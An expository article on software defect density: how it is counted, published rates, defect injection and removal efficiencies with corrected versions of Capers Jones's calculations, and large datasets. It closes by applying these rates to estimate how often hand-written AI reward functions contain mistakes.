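# Software Defect Density: Published Rates, Defects Left After Testing, and What They Imply for Hand-Written AI Objectives

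## What defect density counts

Defect density is the number of known defects in a piece of software divided by the software's size. Engineers usually give it in defects per thousand lines of source code (KLOC), normally excluding comments and blank lines. In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) say that programmers have judged quality this way since the late 1960s, and that the measure has survived because lines and defects are both easy to count. Companies use it to decide whether a program is ready for release and to compare one version with the next. The ratio depends on the code, but also on how hard and how long people searched for defects and what they agreed to count.

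### One bug, from the keyboard to a customer

Suppose a railway company gives a full refund to passengers who cancel fourteen days or more before departure. In the ticketing program, a programmer writes the condition for a full refund as "greater than 14" days instead of "greater than or equal to 14". In its standard for classifying software anomalies, IEEE (2010) calls the programmer's slip an error. The wrong line is a fault, or defect, which is a mistake in a program or its documents that needs correcting, whether or not it has caused trouble. One error can cause several faults. If the programmer had misunderstood the refund rule, both the code and the user manual could have been wrong, a possibility described in *Recording problems (incident count metrics)*, a web text on software measurement.

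A colleague reads the new code and finds an unrelated mistake but misses the one in the refund line. Testers try one cancellation at twenty days and another at ten, and the program handles both correctly. The company releases it. The fault is now a residual (or latent) defect, one that remains in the software after testing and release and may never be found. For eleven weeks nobody cancels on the fourteenth day. Then a passenger does, and gets half the fare. This is a failure, which occurs when circumstances trigger a fault and the running software does something wrong. The passenger complains, a programmer traces the complaint to the refund line and adds one character, and the company records the defect for the first time.

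If, before the repair, forty passengers had cancelled on the fourteenth day, one fault would have caused forty failures. *Recording problems* points out that a program with many faults can also be very reliable, because the conditions that trigger them may be very rare. A count of faults is therefore poor evidence of how often the program fails, which is what passengers care about.

Organisations use these words differently. Some use "defect" for both faults and failures. An IEEE standard reserved "fault" for a defect that appears while the software runs, so a mistake that a reviewer catches before then would be a defect but not a fault. IEEE made the standard inactive in March 2020.

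### Three honest figures for one program

Suppose the refund line is in a 100 KLOC program, with defect counts taken from a worked example in McConnell's *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* (1997). The developers found 650 defects before release, and 50 more came to light afterwards. Suppose also that another 200 remain unnoticed in the code, a number nobody at a real company could know. In that case, the programmers introduced 900 defects in total.

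| Defects counted | Number | Per KLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced during development | 900 | 9.0 |
| Found before release | 650 | 6.5 |
| Found after release | 50 | 0.5 |
| Still unknown | 200 | 2.0 |

McConnell's figure for the example was 7 defects per KLOC, which counts defects found before and after release. A sales manager could correctly quote 0.5, counting only those found after release, and a test manager could correctly quote 6.5, counting only those found before. A researcher interested in how often programmers make mistakes would want 9.

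In real projects, defect density can differ widely depending on whether it counts faults found before or after release. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic, 2013) reports that one release of a telephone switching system had 6.09 faults per KLOC found before release and 0.27 found after it. Mistaking one figure for the other would produce an error of more than a factor of 20.

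Nobody can count the 200 unknown defects directly. In *Software Metrics and Risk*, Fenton and Neil (1999) model four quantities separately: defects introduced, defects detected, residual defects, and the "operational" defects that users run into. The number introduced is never known with certainty, they note, so a published figure for it is a count of defects found, perhaps with an estimate of the rest added. Users also encounter only some of the residual defects. For one module with thorough testing and moderate use, Fenton and Neil's model predicted about 13 residual defects, of which users would encounter about 5.

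The refund bug shows how defects move from one category to another. The day before the passenger cancelled, the company knew of 49 defects found after release, and 201 were still unknown. A day later the numbers were 50 and 200. The density of defects found after release had risen from 0.49 to 0.50 per KLOC, although the code had not changed.

### What moves the ratio while quality stays the same

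Defect density depends on how the program's size is counted. Spreading the refund check over four lines instead of one changes the count of physical lines, but not the count of logical statements or the program's behaviour. Park's *Software Size Measurement* (1992), a report from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, lists the choices behind any such count, including whether to count declarations, generated code, code carried over from an earlier product and code that never runs. Park advised organisations to start with physical lines, while QSM, a software measurement firm, reports that the industry has largely come to prefer logical lines as a guide to effort. Even within one programming language, different counting rules can change a program's size by a factor of up to five, according to *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement*, a web text on the measurement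 researcher Norman Fenton's objections. If the ticket program's line count fell by that factor, its defect density would rise from 0.5 to 2.5.

Defect density also depends on which lines are counted. The second version in McConnell's example has 50,000 new lines and 475 defects, and he divides by the new lines to get 9.5 defects per KLOC. Dividing by all 150,000 lines would give 3.2.

The choice of programming language also distorts defect density. Suppose a team rewrites 5,000 lines of low-level code, with 10 known defects, as 1,000 lines in a more compact language, with 5. The number of defects has halved, but the density has risen from 2 to 5 per KLOC. Function points avoid this problem because they measure program size by what the software does for its users, whatever the language. Allan Albrecht of IBM introduced the method in 1979. As IEEE's *Functional Point Analysis* explains, an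 analyst counts five kinds of item (inputs, outputs, queries, internal files and interfaces to outside files), rates each as simple, average or complex, and adds up the corresponding weights. If the program came to 50 function points, the rewrite would have reduced its density from 0.2 defects per function point to 0.1, correctly showing an improvement. But counting function points takes labour and judgement, and Fenton and Neil call the analysis very hard to do properly. Other researchers don't use program size at all. Goruslu (2026), in *Learning from Past Mistakes*, measured defects at a large software company against the effort that went into the work.

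The numerator also depends on which defects are counted. IEEE's sample scale of severity has five steps, from blocking, where testing cannot continue, down to inconsequential, and the organisation responsible for the software assigns the rating. If the ticket company published only its critical and major defects, and 8 of the 50 qualified, its density after release would fall to 0.08. Researchers also differ over which reports count as defects. *A Longitudinal Study of Static Analysis Warning Evolution* (2019), on open-source projects of the Apache foundation, counted each bug report created in a year as one known defect. Galinac Grbac and colleagues, studying a telephone-exchange product built on Ericsson technology, removed duplicates and counted only finished reports that called for a correction in the source code. Both rules are defensible, but they would give different totals from the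 same records.

Post-release defect density also depends on how long researchers keep counting faults. Fenton and Niclas Ohlsson studied two releases of a telephone switching system and counted as "post-release" every fault from tests at the installation site and from the first year of operation. When Galinac Grbac and colleagues repeated the study, they had no data from operation and counted only faults from site tests. For the first release in the original study, site tests gave 0.07 faults per KLOC and the year of operation another 0.20. Under the later study's cut-off, that release's post-release density would have been 0.07 instead of 0.27, about a quarter as high.

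The number of users matters at least as much. *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement* cites a 1991 report that several Hewlett-Packard systems with no recorded defects after release had never been used. The count also depends on whether anyone looks for defects. In a mailing-list exchange with Martyn (2021), Derek Jones remarked that anyone can write programs with zero defects per KLOC by putting no effort into detecting them. McConnell tells of a colleague who added several hundred lines to a program and saw them compile without an error on the first attempt, because they were inside a block that the compiler was set to skip. Once the colleague moved the code out, the usual number of errors appeared.

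### High density as a sign of good testing

Fenton goes further and argues that a high defect density before release may reflect thorough testing rather than poor code. The evidence came from the study with Ohlsson, which followed the switching system's modules, its separately built parts, from testing into use. In one release, 93% of the faults that testers found were in modules where nobody found any after release, and in the other release 77% were. Fenton and Neil concluded that for a single module the pre-release figure "tells us worse than nothing" about quality. They inferred that testers had tested some modules until few faults remained and had barely tested others, but they had no data on testing effort.

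Replications did not find the reversed pattern. Andersson and Runeson (2007), in *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems*, studied three telecommunications projects and found that modules with many faults before release tended to have many afterwards. Galinac Grbac and colleagues found the same in five further releases, where modules with no post-release faults held between 2% and 26% of the faults from testing. But the replications also lacked data on testing effort, so they do not refute Fenton's explanation for the original case. Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite other work in which the relation between testing faults and field faults changed from one project to the next, though the developers, languages and tools were the same. That work attributed the change to unequal effort on review and testing. A high density before release may therefore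 come from bad code or from good testing, and we cannot tell which from the density alone.

A system's average defect density can also hide much higher densities in some of its parts. *A Rigorous Framework for Software Measurement* describes a commercial system of 1.7 million lines in which users reported 481 distinct faults in a year, about 0.3 per KLOC. Eighty of those faults were in the smallest of its 28 subsystems, which had 4,000 lines and therefore 20 faults per KLOC.

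Companies answer such objections by saying that they keep their definitions constant and compare only their own projects. Fenton's text accepts this as sensible but warns against comparisons outside the company. A general figure for how reliable code can be requires such comparisons, so anyone who wants one needs to know what each number includes, at what stage the defects were counted and for how long.

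### Hand-written AI objectives

A hand-written AI objective is a goal that people write out explicitly for an AI system. It may be a logical formula, a program that grades answers, a set of written rules, or a reward function, which is a rule that scores a system's behaviour so that training can favour whatever scores well. An invented reward function for a cleaning robot could be three lines long:

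```
reward = 10 * rooms_cleaned
reward = reward - minutes_used
reward = reward - 50 * objects_broken
```

Such a reward function is much like the refund line. A person writes it, a machine applies it exactly as written, and a wrong sign or a forgotten case changes the result. This is why defect rates in code can serve as a guide. Programmers have been counting their mistakes for more than half a century, and the counts give at least a starting point for estimating how often people get exact instructions wrong. *Facing the Facts* (2008) extends the measure to spreadsheets, counting defects per unique formula instead of per KLOC. At McConnell's rate of 7 defects per KLOC, there would be one defect in roughly every 48 reward functions of this length. This estimate assumes that a line of an objective goes wrong as often as a line of ordinary code, and in the same ways. But the robot's first line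 could contain no coding mistake and still reward the robot for dirtying a room and cleaning it again.

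## How defects enter code and how many each check removes

McConnell's rate of 7 defects per KLOC covers defects that developers and users found and recorded. Programmers make many more mistakes than that and correct most of them within minutes, before anyone else sees the code. The injection rate is the number of defects that people introduce during development per unit of size, including those they correct themselves. Reviews, inspections and tests then remove defects in stages. Each stage misses some, and some repairs create new ones.

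### Defects introduced

The Team Software Process is a development method from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI). Engineers who use it log each defect they find, the stage at which they introduced it and the time they spent fixing it. Until a team has its own data, SEI (2000) recommends planning for 75 to 150 defects per KLOC, or 100 to 200 if the engineers have not trained in the Personal Software Process, which teaches individuals to keep such logs. Even the lowest of these figures is more than ten times McConnell's rate, but they are starting values for planning, not survey results.

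Much of the gap probably comes from small slips that most companies never record. Vallespir and Nichols (2012), in *An Analysis of Code Defect Injection and Removal in PSP*, studied the logs of 92 engineers who took the PSP course between 2005 and 2010. On average, 46% of an engineer's defects arose in design and 52% in coding. Of the coding defects, 40% were syntax errors, such as mistakes in spelling and punctuation, and SEI expects a compiler (the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) to catch more than 90% of those. The engineers found 62% of their coding defects by rereading their code, 17% when they compiled it and 21% in unit tests, which each test one small piece of a program. Defects found by rereading took an average of 1.9 minutes each to find and fix, and those found in unit tests took 14.4. These were different defects, so the comparison does not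 show that the same mistake would take seven times as long to find and fix if it survived until testing. The programs were also short course exercises, and the engineers differed greatly.

Capers Jones, a consultant who began measuring defects at IBM in the 1970s, counts more kinds of mistake, including errors in requirements and user manuals, and bad fixes, which are repairs that introduce a new defect. His *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (2011) gives approximate US averages from more than 13,000 projects, though other researchers have questioned where the data came from.

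| Origin | Introduced per function point | Delivered per function point | Removed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1.00 | 0.23 | 77% |
| Design | 1.25 | 0.19 | 85% |
| Code | 1.75 | 0.09 | 95% |
| User documents | 0.60 | 0.12 | 80% |
| Bad fixes | 0.40 | 0.12 | 70% |
| Total | 5.00 | 0.75 | 85% |

Coding accounts for 35% of the defects introduced but only 12% of those delivered, while requirements account for 20% of those introduced and 31% of those delivered. Testers who work from a wrong requirement will pass a program that follows it, and defects of this kind have caused serious accidents. The number of defects introduced also varies with project size, from about 2 per function point in the best small projects to about 7 in the worst large applications.

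Comparing Jones's figures with SEI's requires knowing how many lines of code a function point takes. In the earlier example of a rewritten program, a function point took 100 lines in the low-level language and 20 in the compact one. At those sizes, Jones's 1.75 coding defects per function point would be 17.5 per KLOC in the first language and 87.5 in the second. Jones does not say whether the count includes slips that programmers correct before anyone else sees them, so the two sources may not disagree.

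### What each stage finds

Defect removal efficiency is the share of defects that a team removes before release. The efficiency of a single stage, which SEI calls its yield, is the share of defects present when the stage begins that it removes.

Programmers usually check their own new code first. Colleagues may then look it over informally or hold an inspection, a formal group reading meant to find defects before anyone runs the program. Static analysis tools also examine code without running it, searching for patterns known to cause trouble. Testing then starts with unit tests of small pieces of code, followed by function tests of whole features, regression tests to check whether recent changes have broken anything that used to work, and system tests of the complete program.

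Jones gives a range of efficiencies for each stage. Nichols, McHale and colleagues (2018) provide an independent comparison in *Composing Effective Software Security Assurance Workflows*, where they calculated yields from the defect logs of 35 projects. The projects all used the Team Software Process and belonged to three organisations, which made avionics (A), business intelligence (B) and design automation software (C).

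| Stage | Jones: lowest, average, highest | Nichols and colleagues: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one's own code | 25%, 45%, 55% | –, 25%, 24% |
| Informal peer review | 35%, 50%, 60% | – |
| Design inspection | 65%, 87%, 97% | 60%, 48%, 31% |
| Code inspection | 60%, 85%, 96% | 68%, 65%, 37% |
| Static analysis | 65%, 85%, 95% | 12%, 11%, 37% |
| Unit test (manual) | 15%, 38%, 50% | 51%, 55%, 69% |
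| Function test | 33%, 40%, 55% | – |
| Regression test | 35%, 35%, 45% | – |
| System test | 27%, 42%, 55% | – |

The average code inspection yield was near the bottom of Jones's range in two of the organisations and well below it in the third. The average unit test yield was above Jones's highest figure in all three. Yields varied widely between projects. In organisation C, they ranged from 1% to 76% for code inspections and from zero to 99% for unit tests.

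Published rates differ most for static analysis. Jones describes it as highly efficient against "many kinds of coding defects", so the 85% may leave out defects that such tools cannot recognise. Nichols and colleagues measured the defects removed as a share of all those present at the time. They also suspected that engineers at organisation A had used the tool instead of rereading their own code, in which case it may have lowered the total number of defects found. For planning, 12% seems a safer assumption than 85%.

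An inspection's yield also depends on how fast the inspectors read. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet errors, cites a study in which inspectors found faults at a rate of 1.6% when reading 50 lines an hour and 0.6% when reading 200. SEI recommends staying below 200 lines an hour, but about half of the personal code reviews at organisation B went faster. However, when Nichols and colleagues compared whole projects, they found almost no relation between speed and yield. *Sarbanes-Oxley* also estimates that even several rounds of inspection find only about 90% of errors.

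### Evidence from controlled experiments

Yields from company records are uncertain because nobody knows how many defects the programs contained. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using programs whose faults they know. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) gave 74 people small programs that contained 34 known faults in total. Thirty-two of the participants were professional programmers from NASA and a contractor, and the others were advanced students. Each person used a different technique on each of three programs: reading the code, testing it against its specification, or writing tests that would execute every statement.

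The professionals who read the code found 16 percentage points more of the faults than those who tested it, although most of the professionals were more used to testing and the code had no comments. In one group of students, code reading and specification-based testing did equally well, and both did better than statement-based testing. In the other group, the three methods did not differ significantly.

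The experiment also suggests why test yields are low. Testers noticed only 70% of the faults visible in the output on their own screens. A tester can therefore miss a fault either by not choosing an input that triggers it or by not recognising the wrong result. The testers' inputs executed 97% of the statements on average, but coverage did not correlate with the number of faults they found.

This only partly supports Jones's figures. Jones puts the average code inspection about 45 percentage points ahead of the average unit test, nearly three times the gap that Basili and Selby measured among professionals. But their readers worked alone, and a formal group inspection might do better. *What do we know about defect detection methods* (Runeson, Andersson and colleagues, 2006) compared inspection with testing across ten experiments and two case studies and found the results somewhat inconclusive.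 They recommended inspections for requirements and design, and testing for code. The experiments give good reason to read code as well as test it, but not to expect an inspection to remove 85% of the defects.

### Calculating what is left

With an efficiency for each stage, we can estimate how many defects will reach the customer. Suppose N defects enter a stage that finds a share e of them, and a share b of the repairs are bad fixes. The team finds eN defects and creates beN new ones while repairing them. The number left is N − eN + beN, or N × [1 − e(1 − b)]. These defects enter the next stage, so over several stages the multipliers combine:

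```
defects left = defects entering × [1 − e1(1 − b)] × [1 − e2(1 − b)] × ...
```

The formula assumes that the team repairs everything it finds and that nobody notices a bad fix until the next stage.

Jones gives the example of a program with 1,000 function points, 5,000 defects, four stages of testing and a bad-fix rate of 7%. Unit testing removes 38% of the defects, but 7% of the fixes introduce new ones. The fraction left is therefore 1 − 0.38 × 0.93, or 0.6466, which is 3,233 defects. The same calculation applies to the other stages.

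| Stage | Efficiency | Multiplier | Defects left | Jones's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | 38% | 0.6466 | 3,233 | 2,967 |
| Function test | 40% | 0.6280 | 2,030 | 1,780 |
| Regression test | 35% | 0.6745 | 1,369 | 1,114 |
| System test | 42% | 0.6094 | 835 | 613 |

Jones's figures are lower because of an arithmetic mistake. Unit testing finds 1,900 of the 5,000 defects, which leaves 3,100, and the repairs create 133 new ones. Jones subtracts the 133 instead of adding them, then omits bad fixes at function test and subtracts them again at the last two stages. The result of 613 cannot be right, because even perfect repairs would leave 701 defects (5,000 × 0.62 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.58). The printed efficiency of 85.32% does not match the table either, since delivering 613 of 5,000 defects means removing 87.7%.

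The starting figure may also count bad fixes twice, because Jones's average of 5.00 defects per function point already includes 0.40 bad fixes. If the formula starts from 4,600 defects instead, 768 remain, or 0.77 per function point, which is closer than the original result to the 0.75 in Jones's table of averages.

In a second case, Jones adds formal inspections and assumes a more disciplined team. The program starts with 4,500 defects, and 3.5% of repairs are bad fixes.

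| Stage | Efficiency | Multiplier | Defects left | Jones's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 85% | 0.1798 | 809 | 809 |
| Unit test | 42% | 0.5947 | 481 | 457 |
| Function test | 45% | 0.5658 | 272 | 251 |
| Regression test | 40% | 0.6140 | 167 | 147 |
| System test | 47% | 0.5465 | 91 | 76 |

Here Jones correctly adds the bad fixes after the inspections, but then repeats the earlier mistakes. If every repair were perfect, 68 defects would remain. The corrections slightly strengthen Jones's argument, because the second program ships with about a ninth as many defects as the first, rather than an eighth as in the original figures.

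Most of that improvement comes from the inspections. Adding an 85% inspection stage to the first case, and changing nothing else, would cut the remaining defects from 835 to 175. But if the inspections removed only 37%, as code inspections did at organisation C, 547 would remain.

The bad-fix rate has a smaller but still noticeable effect. Jones (2014), in *Software Industry Goals for the Years 2014 through 2018*, gives 7% as typical and says the rate can reach 25% or more in code with very complicated branching. At 25%, the four test stages would leave 1,264 defects instead of 835.

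### Why testing alone stalls

Jones reports that testing without earlier inspections or static analysis seldom removes more than 85% of defects. Under the formula, twelve test stages at 40% each, with 7% bad fixes, would leave 19 of the 5,000 defects, a removal efficiency above 99%. The results differ partly because many projects run fewer stages, and partly because the formula treats each stage's efficiency as independent of what earlier stages found.

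Some defects are much easier to find than others, and the easy ones are found first. *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) models this by giving each fault i a "difficulty" θ_A(i) for each technique A, which is the probability that A misses the fault. The expected number of faults that survive both techniques A and B is the sum of θ_A(i) × θ_B(i) over all faults. Multiplying the number of faults by the two techniques' average miss rates gives the same answer only if the faults that A tends to miss are no harder than average for B.

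Suppose a program has 100 defects, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each test stage finds 70% of the remaining easy defects and 10% of the remaining hard ones, so the first stage finds 40% overall. If no fix introduced new defects, four such stages would give the following results.

| Stage | Left if efficiency stays at 40% | Left with easy and hard defects | Actual efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 40% |
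| 2 | 36 | 45 | 25% |
| 3 | 22 | 38 | 16% |
| 4 | 13 | 33 | 12% |

After four stages, nearly all the remaining defects are hard, so a fifth stage of the same kind would find few. A different technique could find many more. If inspectors found 70% of the hard defects and 10% of the easy ones, an inspection after the first test would leave 27 defects, while a second test would leave 45. Runeson and colleagues concluded that inspection and testing may complement each other because they find different types of defect.

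Jones's two cases may still be valid despite this. If his 42% for system testing came from projects in which other tests had already run, it reflects the earlier removal of the easy defects. But it would then be a mistake to use the same percentage for an extra stage, or for stages in a different order.

Stages can also depend on one another because of the people doing the checking. At organisation B, projects with high yields in personal code review tended to have high yields in code inspection too, which Nichols and colleagues attribute to the similar skills involved. A team that is weak at one check is then likely to be weak at the next, and its program will keep more defects than an estimate based on average efficiencies. A reviewer may also rely on an earlier review. In an experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), researchers planted issues in code and gave some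 developers an automated review to start from. Those developers found barely any planted issues that the automated review hadn't already listed.

Tests also seem to remove a smaller share of defects when a program has many of them. SEI's guidelines estimate that unit testing removes about 90% of defects when there are 5 or fewer per KLOC, but only 50 to 75% when there are many. For integration and system testing, the figure drops from about 80% to between 30 and 65%. One likely reason is that a serious failure stops testers from reaching the code behind it. SEI therefore plans to remove most defects before testing. Of every 100 defects introduced, no more than 15 should remain when unit testing begins, and no more than one when system testing begins.

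Even where more testing would work, it takes a lot of time. An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's gives the example of a 50,000-line product that enters testing with 2,500 defects. Unit tests find half of them, at two or three an hour. The other half take 10 to 20 hours each in system-level tests. The total is between 13,000 and 25,000 hours, or more than a year's work for five developers.

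### What a 90-day count leaves out

A company never knows the full number of defects, so Jones adds the defects the developers found to those customers report in the first 90 days after release. If the developers found 90 and customers reported 10, the efficiency is 90%. The International Software Benchmark Standards Group counts customer reports for only 30 days, which Jones points out makes its figures higher.

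The calculation omits any defect that nobody reports by the deadline, which raises the measured efficiency. In McConnell's example, developers found 650 of the 700 known defects before release, an efficiency of 93%. If there were also 200 unknown defects, as the example supposes, the true efficiency would be 72%.

The same thing could happen in Jones's first case. By the corrected calculation, testers find about 4,479 defects, including some of their own bad fixes, and 835 remain in the delivered software, for an efficiency of 84%. If customers reported a quarter of the 835 within 90 days, the company would record an efficiency of 96%, and a product with few users would score even higher. To the extent that Jones's national average of 85% comes from 90-day counts, it is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of defects that projects removed.

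## What large software datasets report

Published defect densities range from below 0.1 to about 50 defects per KLOC. The most familiar figures come from Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete*. *Software Reliability*, a set of university lecture slides (Malaiya, 2025), quotes the handbook's industry average as "about 15 - 50 errors per 1000 lines of delivered code". For Microsoft applications, McConnell gives 10 to 20 defects per KLOC during in-house testing and 0.5 in released products, citing a 1992 source.

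Another set of figures links defect rates to how an organisation manages its work. SEI's Capability Maturity Model (CMM) rates software organisations from level 1, where people largely improvise, to level 5, where they continually measure and improve their processes. Watts Humphrey, who founded SEI's process programme, wrote in Dr. Dobb's that typical delivered software has about 7.5 defects per KLOC at level 1 and about 1 at level 5.

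*An Overview of Software Defect Density* (Shah, Morisio and Torchiano, 2012) collects densities for 109 projects from earlier papers. The figures for telephone switching systems come from *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system* (Fenton and Ohlsson, 2000) and from Galinac Grbac and colleagues. Coverity's *Scan Report on Open Source Software* (2008) is one of a series for which the company ran its own static analysis tool over millions of lines of code. Silicon UK's *Open Source Code Is As Good As Proprietary, Says Coverity* reports the results for 2011, and TechCentral.ie's *Open source trounces proprietary software for code defects* those for 2013.

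| Source | Year | Sample | Defects counted | Per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McConnell, in Malaiya | 2004 | "Industry average" | Errors in delivered code | 15–50 |
| McConnell, in Malaiya | 1992 | Microsoft applications | In-house testing; released product | 10–20; 0.5 |
| Dr. Dobb's | 2005 | Not stated | Delivered, at CMM level 1; level 5 | 7.5; 1 |
| Shah and colleagues | 2012 | 109 projects from 19 papers | Post-release | Mean 7.47, median 4.3 |
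| Fenton and Ohlsson | 2000 | 2 releases of a switching system | Pre-release; site tests and first year of use | 6.09 and 5.97; 0.27 and 0.63 |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues | 2013 | 5 releases of a similar product | Pre-release; site tests only | 1.06–3.47; 0.20–0.83 |
| Silicon UK | 2011 | 37 million lines open source, 300 million proprietary | Reported by Coverity's tool | 0.45; 0.64 |
| TechCentral.ie | 2013 | Open-source projects; 493 proprietary projects | Reported by Coverity's tool | 0.59; 0.72 |

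### The wording of McConnell's average

McConnell uses "delivered" to describe the code, not the errors, so the range could include all errors found in that code, even before delivery, or only those that remained when customers received it. If it includes errors found in testing, Microsoft's total of 10.5 to 20.5 per KLOC overlaps with the lower part of the range. If it includes only errors that reached customers, Microsoft's products had 30 to 100 times fewer errors per KLOC than average.

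The range is also uncertain. Shah's doctoral thesis, *Empirical Characterization of Software Quality* (2014), gives an industry range of about 1 to 25 errors per KLOC for delivered projects. The wording is close to McConnell's, so the two ranges may come from different editions of the same book. Malaiya takes the range of 15 to 50 from a passage in the second edition, published in 2004, but the works cited in that passage date from 1990 and 1992, so the figures are best treated as historical. Malaiya also traces the often repeated claim of "0 defects in 500,000 lines" for the Space Shuttle's software to the same passage.

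Newer benchmarks are not necessarily based on better evidence. Malaiya's slides list "modern industry standards" of less than 0.1 defects per KLOC for critical software, 1 to 3 for high-quality business systems and up to 10 for typical business applications. These figures come from a 2024 guide on the website of Graphite, a software company, and the slides mention no sample behind them.

### Post-release defects in 109 projects

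Shah and colleagues searched six journals and two large databases, and kept 19 of nearly 3,800 papers. According to Shah's thesis, a paper qualified if it gave a post-release defect density or enough data to calculate one. To calculate density, the team divided the number of post-release defects in the observed period by the program's size at the end of that period. The papers stated the density for 46% of the projects. The team calculated it for another 45% and extrapolated from averages for the rest.

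After the team excluded one project with 120 defects per KLOC, the densities ranged from 0.05 to nearly 50. A minority of projects with high densities raised the mean to 7.47, so the median of 4.3 is a better guide to a typical project.

| Group | Projects | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed source | 77 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Open source | 32 | 4.66 | 2.75 |
| C | 43 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Java | 45 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
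| C++ | 11 | 8.73 | 1.3 |
| Up to 400 KLOC | 88 | 8.63 | 5.3 |
| 400 to 2,000 KLOC | 15 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Over 2,000 KLOC | 5 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Open-source projects had about half the defect density of closed-source ones, and Java projects had a lower density than C projects. But 39 of the 43 C projects were closed source, while more than half of the Java projects were open source, so the sample cannot show whether language, development style, or neither caused the differences.

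Project size had a larger effect. In Shah's regression, a project ten times as large had a 54% lower defect density on average, although size accounted for only 22% of the variation. A second sample in the thesis, from a public data repository, had the same pattern. Its small closed-source projects, averaging 12 KLOC, had 4.67 defects per KLOC, and its large ones, averaging 437 KLOC, had 1.6.

Shah suggests that large projects invest more in testing. If so, this could be consistent with Jones's claim that large projects introduce more defects per function point. Another possible reason is that defects in large programs take longer to find. The Ganssle Group's *Latent Defects*, an article on embedded systems that draws on Jones's data, notes that users of a large program find a smaller share of its defects in the first year.

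Few of the 19 papers explained their method for counting lines or their definition of a defect. Shah also expects publication bias towards projects with low densities, since a company with poor results has little reason to publish them. That would make the true median for all software higher than 4.3.

### What the code scans measure

Coverity's densities of around 0.6 per KLOC count only the defects that its own tool reports, so they are not directly comparable with the median of 4.3, which is several times higher. The tool cannot detect, for example, that a railway company's refund starts at fifteen days when it should start at fourteen.

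Nichols and colleagues measured static analysis yields of 11% to 37% at three organisations. If Coverity's tool recognised a similar share of all defects, 0.6 per KLOC would correspond to a total of roughly 1.6 to 5.5 per KLOC. Even that might be too low for projects that had already used the service for years, because developers fix what the tool reports and the defects it can't recognise remain. Users of the free service fixed nearly 50,000 defects in 2013, according to Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Report Finds Open Source Software Quality Outpaces Proprietary Code* (2014).

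The comparison between open-source and proprietary code also changed from year to year. Open source had the lower density in 2011, but DevX reports practically equal figures for 2012, 0.69 for open source and 0.68 for proprietary code. Open source had the lower density again in 2013. Synopsys' *2014 Coverity Scan Report* (2015), which covered C, C++, Java and C# together, gave open source a density of 0.61. These changes may have little to do with quality. Silicon UK noted that Coverity introduced a new version of its tool in 2011 that found more defects in any code, and the set of projects also varied.

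TechWeb's *Open Source Quality Improving, But Development Assumptions Need Revising* reports that, on average, 13.2% of the defects flagged in the 2008 scans were false alarms. Synopsys calls 1.0 defects per KLOC the accepted industry standard for good software, but a program that meets this standard in a scan could also contain several times that many defects that the tool cannot detect.

### A few modules hold most of the faults

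Fenton and Ohlsson also examined how faults were spread across the switching system, studying 140 modules with 1,669 faults in one release and 246 modules with 3,646 faults in the next. In the earlier release, a fifth of the modules accounted for 60% of the pre-release faults, and the proportion was almost identical in the later release. Faults found after release were even more concentrated.

| Study | Share of pre-release faults in the worst 20% of modules | Share of post-release faults in the worst 10% |
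|---|---|---|
| Fenton and Ohlsson, 2 releases | 60% | 80% and 100% |
| Andersson and Runeson, 3 projects | 63–70% | 59–74% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues, 5 releases | 63–80% | 39–62% |

Some concentration is inevitable when there are few faults. The earlier of Fenton and Ohlsson's releases had a post-release density of 0.27 faults per KLOC, or about 71 faults in total. All of them were in 14 of the 140 modules, whereas random placement among modules of equal size would have spread them over about 56.

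The 14 worst modules contained only 12% of the code, so size doesn't fully explain their faults. In the two later studies, the correlation between a module's length and its total number of faults ranged from 0.05 to 0.62 across eight cases. Length accounted for less than 40% of the variation in the highest case and less than 15% in the other seven. Measures of code complexity were no better at predicting faults. Queen Mary University of London's *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* reports that they closely tracked length in Fenton and Ohlsson's data, and that length predicted fault density very poorly.

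Some researchers have found much higher densities in very small modules. In Shah's repository sample, open-source modules of up to 283 lines averaged 33.2 defects per KLOC, while the largest modules averaged 0.6. But a single fault gives a 20-line module a density of 50 per KLOC and a 2,000-line module a density of 0.5. Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite a warning that comparing density with module length can create such a pattern by itself, because density is calculated by dividing by length.

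Results from earlier tests were a better guide. In the five releases that Galinac Grbac and colleagues studied, the number of faults found in a module during function testing correlated with the number found during system testing at 0.82 to 0.96. They also cite studies of the open-source programs Eclipse and Apache in which 20% of the files or modules held 60% or more of the faults, so faults are also concentrated in software other than telephone exchanges.

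### Which defects escape testing

*What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared individual defects, whereas the telephone studies compared modules, and it did so on a much larger scale. It matched 7,128 post-release defects with an equal number of pre-release defects from the same open-source projects. Of these 14,256 defects, 8,020 were in C or C++ and 6,236 were in Java.

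To find them, they searched the projects' histories for changes whose descriptions contained "fix", "bug", "resolve" or "patch", and extracted the code of each affected function from before and after the repair. They then linked each repair to its bug report. A report with steps to reproduce the problem and a description of the user's system usually meant a post-release defect, while a mention of a failed automated test meant a pre-release one. If the text was inconclusive, they considered whether the reporter belonged to the project. They discarded cases with conflicting evidence. When they checked 400 classifications by hand, 12 were wrong.

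Of the 36 measures compared, function age differed most between pre-release and post-release defects. A randomly chosen post-release defect is in an older function than a randomly chosen pre-release defect about 81% of the time in C and C++, and about 69% of the time in Java. (These percentages are converted from the paper's effect sizes, 0.63 and 0.39, where zero would mean no difference.) The difference in function length was negligible in both C/C++ and Java. Post-release defects in C and C++ also tended to be in functions that programmers had changed more, but in Java this difference was negligible.

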